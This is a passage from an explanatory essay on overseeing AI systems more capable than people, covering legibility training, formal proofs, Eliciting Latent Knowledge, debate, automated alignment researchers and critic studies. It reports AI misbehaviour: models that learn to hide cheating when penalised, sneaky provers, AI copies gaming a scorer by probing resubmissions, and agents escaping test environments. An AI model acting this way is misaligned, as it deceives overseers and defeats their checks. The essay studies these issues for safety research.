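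The study is small, and the last grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, so the second set could have been easier. They compared teaching their AI student a concept with teaching it random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no comparison group for the grandmasters. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might simply have become more willing to pick an odd-looking move. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues say more cautiously that the result suggests an improvement.

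Teaching failed for one concept, which involved gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle chose a different move in a later one. Schut and colleagues think people may need more examples to learn some concepts. They also point out that AlphaZero can play moves that depend on more calculation than a person can do, and that teaching can't give people that capacity.

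It is hard to say how soon human concepts would stop being enough to follow AI reasoning in other fields. The first filter used an AI student, so it doesn't show that people couldn't learn the other 97.6%. But chess is a favourable case. Schut and colleagues picked grandmasters because they were close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from examples, without needing a language to describe the concepts. There may be no one that close to the level of a system that designs proteins. Even in chess, only a few people in the world learned from the examples, and a grandmaster who now finds AlphaZero's move may still be unable to explain to anyone else why it is right.

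### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Instead of teaching people more, developers can train a system to write for readers who know less. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems. They call a solution *legible* if people accept it when it is right and similar-looking wrong solutions don't fool them. They used a strong model, the *prover*, and a weak one, the *verifier*, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation in their main example. Training went in rounds:

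1. The verifier learns to tell the prover's correct solutions from its incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, so old tricks stop working, and start again.

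For comparison, OpenAI researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that human contractors, given 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones.

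The helpful prover avoided this. By the end of training, contractors judged its solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's, and it solved many more problems than that model. But it achieved only half the gain in accuracy that came from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. A developer whose competitors trained for correctness alone would have a strong reason to do the same.

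Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second, the *translator*, rewrite the solution so that a weak verifier can check it. Their solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% were still right after translation. A single model that they trained roughly the way Kirchner and colleagues did got only 22.3%, perhaps partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test the translations on people, so we don't know whether people would find them any easier to check.

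A solution can be legible without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility lets a reader verify an answer while ignoring how the model reached it. Kim and Lee call their translator faithful, but they mean only that it gives the same final answer as the solver. The reasoning a person reads is not the solver's own, so the bank's directors could not use such a translation to find out what else their system might have removed.

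Kirchner and colleagues' results also depended on the capability gap. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. With a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were also hard to read. Poorly chosen training settings might explain this failure, but the researchers suspect that a verifier that is too limited cannot check solutions. If people fell that far behind AI systems, writing for their level might not help.

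The contractors were short of time but not far behind in skill, and most adults could check school mathematics in a few minutes. Both studies also needed problems with known answers. The training produces a sneaky prover as well as a helpful one, and in a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws, contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on.

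### Norvig's argument for judging by results

All these methods assume that people need to follow the reasoning. Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, questioned this in a talk in Sydney on 22 June 2017. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* quotes him as saying that people decide first and explain when asked, and that the explanation may not be the true one. Developers could train a second AI system to explain the first, but Norvig thought its explanations might have the same problem.

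His example was a rejected loan application. The lender tells the applicant that he had too little collateral, which may be true, but the real reason may have been the colour of his skin. The applicant can't tell from the explanation which reason decided it. Someone who looks at the lender's decisions across many different cases can detect a bias that no single decision reveals.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, with the same range of incomes and collateral, and approves 70% from one group and 55% from the other. Chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. The gap would remain even if every rejection letter gave a plausible reason. The comparison doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine made the decisions, or on how much more capable the machine is than its overseers.

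Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* presents Norvig as arguing that machines shouldn't have to explain themselves. His remarks in Computerworld are milder, since he also says it is good to have the explanation. Axios contrasts him with David Ferrucci, who led IBM's Watson project and wants an explanation he can criticise before he relies on a computer's answer.

Ferrucci's demand makes most sense for a decision with few comparable cases. A government deciding whether to build a dam can't look at a thousand similar dams, and the results may take decades to arrive. The reasoning may be the only thing people can examine beforehand.

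Random tests can also miss rare failures. If the bank tries 3,000 randomly chosen payments and all go through correctly, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would go wrong. With a million payments a day, that could still mean hundreds of daily mistakes. The random sample may also include hardly any payments in which a customer presses the button twice. Norvig's method works best when someone already suspects what to count, and an explanation can prompt that suspicion.

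### What a checked proof certifies

A formal proof covers every case at once, including those nobody thought to try. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks each step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

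The checker could save human readers a lot of time. A specialist who needed two weeks to check each of the 722 manuscripts would take almost 28 years. If she could trust the checker with the proofs and needed only a day to read each theorem and its definitions, she would finish in about three working years.

When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions. A person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the manuscript claims in ordinary language. The two can differ in small ways. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. If someone recorded account balances as natural numbers, Lean would accept a proof that no account is ever overdrawn, however much the customers spent. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict one another, in which case anything follows from them.

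Someone also has to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but a person has to decide whether they are acceptable, and whether the result is new and important. She may learn little from the proof about why the theorem is true, because a machine-checkable proof may consist of thousands of small steps with no idea she could use elsewhere.

Formal proofs can cover software too. The bank could require a proof that the new program never pays twice for the same order, and the directors would not have to choose between the engineer and the AI reviewer. But someone would have to define "the same order". If the definition treated each press of the button as a new order, the checker could accept the proof and customers would still pay twice. The proof would also need an assumption about the database. If it assumed that the database rejected duplicates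 and the database did not, the proof would be worthless. The directors and their engineers could at least discuss these questions without reading the code.

Many questions about AI systems cannot be stated formally, such as whether a summary is fair or a research plan is wise. A proof about payments also would not show why the first system removed the check. If it did so to speed up its tests, it may remove another safeguard from the next program, and the directors would have to know which safeguard to ask about before anyone could prove it was still there.

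## The case that neither experts nor AI systems can be relied on

A proof can rule out a double payment once someone knows to ask about it. But if the bank's AI system were far more capable than the directors and their engineer, they would not know most of the questions to ask. Some researchers conclude that no explanation, from an expert or from another AI system, could make such a system safe to trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued this for years. He accepts that AI systems may explain themselves very well, but argues that people could not tell whether an excellent explanation was true or false.

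### Training on outputs that nobody can evaluate

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay listing his reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that people will be unable to tell good outputs from bad ones when they train the systems that matter most. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want a highly capable system because it can find plans that they can't.
2. Those plans rely on facts that people don't know, so people can't foresee the consequences by reading the plans.
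3. If people reward a plan anyway, they reward it for looking good to them.
4. People's mistakes follow patterns, and a capable system can learn the patterns.
5. Enough training therefore produces a system that is very good at winning approval, whether or not its plans are good.

Yudkowsky argues that although people can check a proof they could never have found, they can't necessarily check a plan, because a plan takes effect in a world they only partly understand. He thinks that if people can foresee everything a system's plan will do, the system must be much weaker than they are in that area.

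The game of Go provides a small example of training against a weak judge. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate with Christiano and Amodei in 2018, is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. In a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he says that a Go program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work against that opponent and loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a good amateur, noticed his own play getting worse after too many games against weak players.

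A judge's good record may be a poor predictor of how she will do against a strong arguer. Suppose only one false argument in 10,000 would fool her, and the arguer can predict her reaction to each argument before choosing one. If it considers ten false arguments, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that works. The chance rises to 63% if it considers 10,000 and to above 99.99% if it considers 100,000, even though the judge is equally careful in all three cases. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the example leaves out an opponent who, in a debate, could warn her.

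Yudkowsky doubts that hearing both sides would be enough. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that he and Paul Christiano had disagreed about alignment for years, and that people who followed the argument couldn't work out who was right. Both men were human and, as far as he knew, honest. He saw no reason why people would do better with AI systems that might be lying. This is a fair warning about open-ended disputes, but he and Christiano were mostly arguing about a future that nobody could check, and they had no rules to narrow the dispute to one fact that a listener could verify.

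### The diamond and the camera

Even without a skilled persuader, training on human approval can go wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Another part searches for actions that lead to video that people would be happy with.

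The search might select actions that let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. To forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor probably has to represent the picture and the theft. The system then has information that the people watching the video lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means getting the system to report that information to them.

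One obvious approach is to train another part, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* would answer with what the predictor has computed, while a *human simulator* would answer with what it predicts a person watching the video would believe.

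| What happened | What the camera shows | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | A diamond | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief took it in full view | An empty stand | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief took it and put up a picture | A diamond | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

If a case with a picture got into the training data, people would mark the direct translator's answer wrong and the simulator's right. They could catch this thief by adding cameras, hiring specialists or using AI assistants. But the simulator could learn to predict what those better-informed people would believe, and it would still give false answers whenever the tampering fooled them.

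Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider many remedies and for each one describe a possible system that would defeat it. For example, training could favour the simpler reporter. But if the predictor represents the vault in terms very unlike ours, translating them might be more complicated than imitating a person. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal after one counterexample. Their report shows that a system trained on approval may learn to tell people what they would believe anyway. It doesn't measure how often this happens, and ordinary training might produce the direct translator.

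Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, has shown a milder gap between the problems it reports and those it can recognise. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* says that users noticed glaring problems in the model's work that it hadn't mentioned, and that it identified them immediately when asked. That is encouraging, but those users already suspected a problem and could check the reply.

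The diamond problem doesn't require an explanation, because a truthful "it is gone" would be enough. A truthful account of a system's reasons may be harder to get. Like Norvig, Irving says in the 80,000 Hours interview that both people and models often justify an answer only after reaching it. The bank's directors might therefore do better to ask whether the database rejects duplicates than why the first system removed the check, though they would still need a way to get the direct translator.

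### Penalties that teach concealment

Paul Christiano doubts that it is enough for developers to penalise AI systems they catch cheating. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself in the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. According to the published introduction to the lectures, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

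A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to notice. A model does 1,000 tasks and cheats on 100. An inspector catches the 80 clumsy cases and misses the 20 well-hidden ones. The developer then trains the model on the inspector's verdicts.

| What the model learns | Cases of cheating left | Cases the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
| To stop cheating | 0 | 0 |
| To stop the clumsy kind | 20 | 0 |
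| To stop half of the clumsy kind and hide the rest | 60 | 0 |

The inspector's report is identical each time, whether the inspector is a person or another AI system. A second inspector, whose verdicts are never used in training, could tell the three models apart if it could spot well-hidden cheating. But if the developer keeps discarding models that this inspector flags and training new ones, it will gradually select for models that get past this inspector too.

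The word "sometimes" matters in the claim, since penalties may also stop a good deal of cheating. In the first lecture, Christiano calls the existing fixes "promising but partial". He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and lower if they don't, but stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. MIRI's researchers are more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

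### Where Yudkowsky and Irving part

Yudkowsky and Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they thought the other might reject, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how much he disagreed. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky first claimed that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them can achieve *superalignment*, which means aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

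Irving accepts much of the case against relying on present methods, though. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that any of these methods would keep working with superintelligent systems. He thinks obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find, threaten every form of scalable oversight, including amplification and Constitutional AI. He also basically agrees that capable systems will tend to seek power and resources because these are useful for almost any plan.

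He also does not trust good behaviour to carry over from familiar situations to new ones. Around 2022 he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model that answered factual questions and mostly avoided racist replies. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it kept avoiding racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. He argues that developers today have a similar problem on a larger scale, because all their evidence comes from systems that people can still supervise.

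Irving's disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore mainly about whether people can find a method that works. One of his hopes is that alignment doesn't have to be exact. If a system starts out close enough to good behaviour and helps to supervise its own further training, it might correct small errors instead of adding to them. Irving says he doesn't know whether this is true, and that if alignment needs a very precise target, "we're not going to make it".

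He also hopes that a rival of equal skill could help. He gives the example of Robert Moses, the New York official who drafted bills with hidden clauses that gave him power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. A rival as skilled as Moses could have pointed them out in time, and the legislators, though weak judges, could have understood them once shown. Debate helps most in a case like this, where the danger was in a few lines of English, and less when the danger comes from a thousand steps that each look fine.

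Irving's plans for Resolution suggest that mathematical results could change his mind. He wants mathematicians to build simple models of superintelligent systems and find out which oversight methods work in them. He says a result showing that the problem is hard would be valuable, and that people might learn from it that they need to pause. Yudkowsky's argument is harder to test before anyone builds a superintelligent system, because he would expect oversight to succeed with weaker systems, whose work people can check. Irving also doesn't think today's experiments reach the conditions that worry him, because models can argue back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy falls, whereas people can debate for hours.

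### A small advantage for truth

Supporters of debate agree that people can't check everything unaided, and the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that people need AI help. That conclusion contradicts Yudkowsky's inference from "people can't evaluate the output" to "nobody can train on it properly".

Some go further and say that debate can work even if truth has only a small advantage. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, credits Bowman (2024) with the idea that a large enough group of judges, voting on whether an argument is true, could reduce the number of false claims they accept to zero. If each judge is right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 judges is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right 99.9% of the time. This argument depends on a strong arguer doing at least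 slightly better when defending the truth than when defending a falsehood.

The calculation fails if the same argument fools most of the judges. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but only 10% of the time on the tenth, where the false side has an unusually persuasive argument. Each judge is still right 55% of the time overall. With thousands of judges, the majority will be right on the first nine and wrong on the tenth almost every time. Adding judges would make the wrong verdict on the tenth more certain, and a system that learned to find persuasive false arguments would make such questions more common. For the majority to be reliable, judges must tend to favor the true side on each kind of question, which is a much stronger requirement than favoring it on average.

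Developers can also train and test the judges. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a research agenda in which a human judge moderates debates between AI systems. If some trick keeps fooling the judges, developers can teach them to recognise it or change the rules to prevent it. On this view, the judge can improve, unlike the Go program's opponent, whose strength never changes.

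OpenAI's trials with human debaters give some support to both sides, since new rules dealt with several tricks but not obfuscated arguments. Tests of judges, like sandwiching, work only while experts can mark the answers. Even if judges were reliable and there were no exploration hacking or obfuscated arguments, debate would ensure only that training rewards the right behaviour, which Buhl and colleagues describe as part of the alignment problem.

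### Help that has to last only a while

People may not have to solve oversight for a superintelligence directly. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, still hopes for the automated alignment researcher that his OpenAI team set out to build, and wants people to trust it more than they trust themselves. Transformer quotes him calling this "much easier" than aligning systems smarter than people. On this view, Yudkowsky may be right about systems far beyond us, but the first system people have to trust need not be that advanced.

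Irving and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute dispute this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Irving explained the argument to 80,000 Hours by comparing alignment research with research that makes AI more capable. A mistake in capability research produces a weak model, and developers eventually notice because the model is no use to them. One development version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached an apparently superhuman rating by playing against itself and then lost heavily to a human, so the developers changed something and tried again.

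A mistake in alignment research can produce a highly capable system with the wrong aims. Irving supposes, for illustration, that each new superintelligent system has a 20% chance of turning out weak and a 20% chance of taking over the world. Over five generations, weak systems would set the developers back by about one generation, but the chance of avoiding a takeover in all five would be only 33% (0.8⁵).

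AI researchers can speed up experiments on present systems, but those experiments may not show what will change when systems become more capable than people. Someone has to judge whether the results will carry over, and no simple score measures that. Irving grants that people get some evidence from current models, so they have a little more than a single attempt. He also accepts that the same difficulty might slow capability research once people can no longer check the work. He doesn't expect this, but it would slow the growth of the capability gap and give the temporary help longer to succeed.

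An AI system could also mislead people about its own alignment research without intending to deceive them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because they lose reward for doing so. Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks models are better at saying things that sound right than things that are right. Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

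There may also be too little time. Aschenbrenner expects millions of automated researchers to help solve alignment, but he worries in Situational Awareness that less than a year might separate recognisably human-level systems from far more alien ones. Methods that worked on the earlier systems could stop working on the later ones, just as failures became catastrophic. Help from the earlier systems is useful only if it produces better methods before people need them.

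### Slowing down, pausing or banning

Yudkowsky doesn't expect better methods to arrive in time, so he wants governments to prevent superintelligence from being built. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, a notice of his debate with the computer scientist Mark Miller, describes his policy as an international treaty that bans anyone from building it. Miller shares many of his long-term goals but opposes the treaty because he thinks a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence ends up in control, which he considers the greatest danger. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien kept up their campaign after AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environments in 2026. Their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) describes swarms of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet.

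Irving also told 80,000 Hours that he wants companies to slow down now. He doesn't think anyone can stop progress altogether, but he wants time to make oversight work, because the safe methods may be slower and more expensive than the unsafe ones. A company in a race would lose if it used a method that made development two to ten times slower, but it might be able to use that method during a pause of a few months. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders, could be enough for a slowdown.

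Christiano's doubts about the existing fixes lead him to a similar policy. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if they must. His proposals include transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Leike's approach depends less on a pause, but it requires knowing when an AI system can be trusted to take over the research. If people can't judge that from its explanations, they will need other evidence.

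## Do AI systems already judge AI work better than experts do?

One way to test this is to give an AI system and a human expert the same piece of AI work, containing a known flaw, and see which of them finds it. This shows how the two compare now, but not how well oversight would hold up against a system far more capable than people.

### Catching bugs in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared human reviews of ChatGPT's code with critiques from CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained for this task. The human reviewers were OpenAI contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes over each review. Contractors from the same pool then rated the critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

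In one test, contractors hid subtle bugs in code and recorded what they were. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did. In another test, the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, and raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. Both tests put CriticGPT at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the contractors had been asked to pick bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, and the second test included only mistakes that a person had already noticed.

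McAleese and colleagues think the gap arose mostly because the human reviews were shorter. Some reviewers also didn't know the software library involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. They think one could surely find people who would beat the models, so the result applies to experienced paid reviewers, not to the best programmers.

The models also raised more false alarms than people did, either by reporting bugs that didn't exist or by flagging trivial ones. A longer list of warnings is more likely to include the real bug, but the extra false alarms can cancel out that advantage. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes to a program contain a serious bug, and an engineer has time to check 50 warnings.

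| | Real bugs flagged | False alarms | Real bugs the engineer finds in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer that flags a lot | 18 | 200 | About 4 |
| Reviewer that flags little | 14 | 20 | 14 |

The first reviewer is better at finding bugs, but the second gets more of them fixed. OpenAI designed a later code reviewer to be more like the second, accepting that it would miss slightly more bugs so that developers would trust its warnings. That reviewer now automatically checks every proposed change to the company's code.

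McAleese and colleagues also ran their critic on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, another person read the critique and reconsidered the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers to a similar extent. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and a person who reads a confident critique may accept it even when it's wrong.

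The code in these tests was short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines. The bank's missing safeguard could be such a bug, since the reviewer would have to notice that something in the old program has no counterpart anywhere in the new one.

On the other hand, a contractor who spends 50 minutes on a short piece of code may be more careful than the person an AI reviewer would replace. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they check AI agents' work. The developers said agents' code was difficult to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A developer who took this shortcut would have accepted the bank's program. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim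 for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

### Saying what the flaw is

A reviewer can correctly judge that a solution is flawed but misidentify the error. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured these two abilities separately. They collected long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Experts had marked the solutions as correct or flawed and, in most cases, described the errors. The researchers then asked eight AI models from 2024 and 2025 to judge whether each solution was flawed and identify any errors.

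The table compares the best model on each task with human experts. The scores for finding flaws run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of sound work that a checker accepted with the share of accepted work that was sound. The scores for explaining are the percentage of flaws for which the checker described the same error as the answer key.

| Material | Finding: best model | Finding: experts | Explaining: best model | Explaining: experts |
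|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | Not tested | Not tested | 40% | 26% |
| Answers on US law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Answers on Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Answers on surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

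Recchia and colleagues used an AI model, o3, rather than people as the comparison for explaining errors in science and mathematics, and they gave it both the correct solution and the flawed one. Those results therefore don't show how AI systems compare with experts at this task.

The largest gap is in the medical exam answers, where the human baseline was a single clinician. Of the 222 answers, 160 were flawed. The clinician scored 0.55, a poor result given that a checker who accepted every answer would have scored 0.44. Recchia and colleagues think several clinicians working together, as they did to produce the answer key, might have done better. On the surgery answers, the human baseline was a majority vote of three clinicians, and it scored about the same as the best model. An AI system that beats one doctor may therefore not beat three, although the two sets contain different questions,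 so the panel may not fully explain the difference in results.

The scoring may also have favoured the models. Each AI figure comes from whichever of the eight models did best on that task, so the AI results benefit somewhat from luck. Another AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and Recchia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured certain styles of explanation. An expert who described the right error in an unusual way could have lost credit. The surgery comparison for experts included only 39 flawed sentences, so a difference of three percentage points there means very little.

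Some models were much better at recognizing flawed work than at identifying what was wrong with it. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognizing flawed science solutions, but worse at identifying the error. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap with summaries. Having the correct solution also helps. The best model identified the first error in the science solutions 69.1% of the time, while o3 did so 78.5% of the time when it could compare the flawed solution with the correct one. An AI reviewer would not have that help on a problem nobody has solved.

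Arguments with the right verdict and the wrong reason are the hardest to judge and the closest to the bank's problem. Suppose the bank's engineer says the program is unsafe because it rounds payments incorrectly, when it rounds them correctly but no longer checks for duplicates. The directors would be right to hold back the launch, but they would then have someone rewrite the rounding and launch a program that still pays twice. The best model caught this kind of mistake 40% of the time and experts caught it 26% of the time, so neither is reliable. The experts often disagreed about these arguments, so some of the arguments may have no single correct diagnosis.

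Even a checker with a perfect score on these tasks would only have identified what is wrong with a piece of work, such as a misread blood test. An expert explanation also has to cover why the system misread the test and whether it will misread the next one.

### When the experts are the answer key

For some work, such as reporting the news fairly, expert opinion is the only standard available for checking answers. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) built AI judges to assess AI systems' answers about the news. They interviewed experts, turned the experts' reasoning into written standards, and adjusted the judges until their verdicts were similar to the experts'.

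Experts judging whether answers were neutral agreed with each other at 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge scored 0.86 against the experts' agreed verdicts, on the same kind of measure that Recchia and colleagues used for finding flaws. General-purpose models without the experts' standards did much worse than the specially built judges at assessing the quality of the sources that answers cited. Forum AI, the organisation behind the work, builds judges of this kind, so it has an interest in that result.

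A test like this counts any disagreement with the experts as the AI judge's mistake, so it can't show the AI doing better than they do. Goldman's certifiers have the same problem when a candidate knows more than they do. The test does show that an AI judge can apply experts' standards to far more answers than the experts could read, though Goldfarb and colleagues still needed the experts to say what those standards were.

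### Nine copies of Claude and two researchers

All of these tests cover finished work, but researchers also have to judge their own ideas as they go and decide which to pursue. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares AI systems with people on a small piece of alignment research. The problem was the one OpenAI had studied with GPT-2 and GPT-4, in which a strong model has to learn from a weak model's flawed judgements. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

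Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The copies shared their findings in a forum and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. The run cost about $18,000.

The comparison shows that $18,000 of computing can produce a much better score than two researchers in a week, which may be what a company cares about. It doesn't show that Claude has better ideas per hour than a researcher, because the researchers had much less time. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 112 hours together, about a seventh of what the copies of Claude had. They were also adjusting other people's methods, while the copies could invent their own.

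The advantage shrank when Anthropic tested the methods on mathematics and code problems. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models, and found no statistically significant improvement.

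Anthropic's post says this last trial used the most effective method, but the technical report, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, calls it one of the top methods and gives its original score as 0.78. The gain on Sonnet 4 was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they failed to get useful signals out of the larger model, and they tested only one method, so the trial isn't strong evidence that the approach fails at full scale.

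Some copies of Claude also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignore the teacher.
- On code, one ran the programs to see whether they worked, when it was supposed to train a model to predict this.
- Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest.
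- Some changed a single answer, resubmitted and watched the score. If the score rose, the new answer was correct.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and the copies also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This counts against the experts' ability to predict what such systems will do. But once the experts looked, they could understand both the tricks and the legitimate methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who include Jan Leike, say that understanding and verifying the methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. That supports Leike's claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it, at least for ideas of this kind. The researchers expect that ideas that are hard to verify will eventually appear if developers reward only the score.

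### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

In a later, larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten common faults in language models, including sycophancy, deception and invented facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small model. Automatic tests scored every attempt and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

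For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the faults. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the researchers then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On the four faults where a human idea improved the model without damaging its other abilities, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat it.

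Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents also had more chances to get a high score by luck, since they tried about 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas per fault. If every method were equally good and scores varied randomly by about three points either way, the best of 150 would look about eight points better than it really was, and the best of four about three points better. The agents would then lead by about five points through chance alone.

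The agents' top methods also improved the models on tests the agents had never seen, for all ten faults, so luck isn't the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. This is probably better evidence than the contest, because both groups could revise their methods and had the same tests. It suggests that an experienced researcher's advice on where to begin added little. Human research may still have helped the agents, since both groups began by reading the published literature.

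The study also tested a practical way to get explanations from AI systems. Before each attempt, the agent had to write a short paper on how its method worked and why it might help, and it could not edit the paper after seeing the result. An AI reviewer compared the paper with the code and rejected the attempt if the two differed or the paper left out something important. The bank could require the same of its programming system, along with a list of every safeguard the system removed. Such a check can show that an explanation matches the code, but not that the stated reasons are the system's actual reasons.

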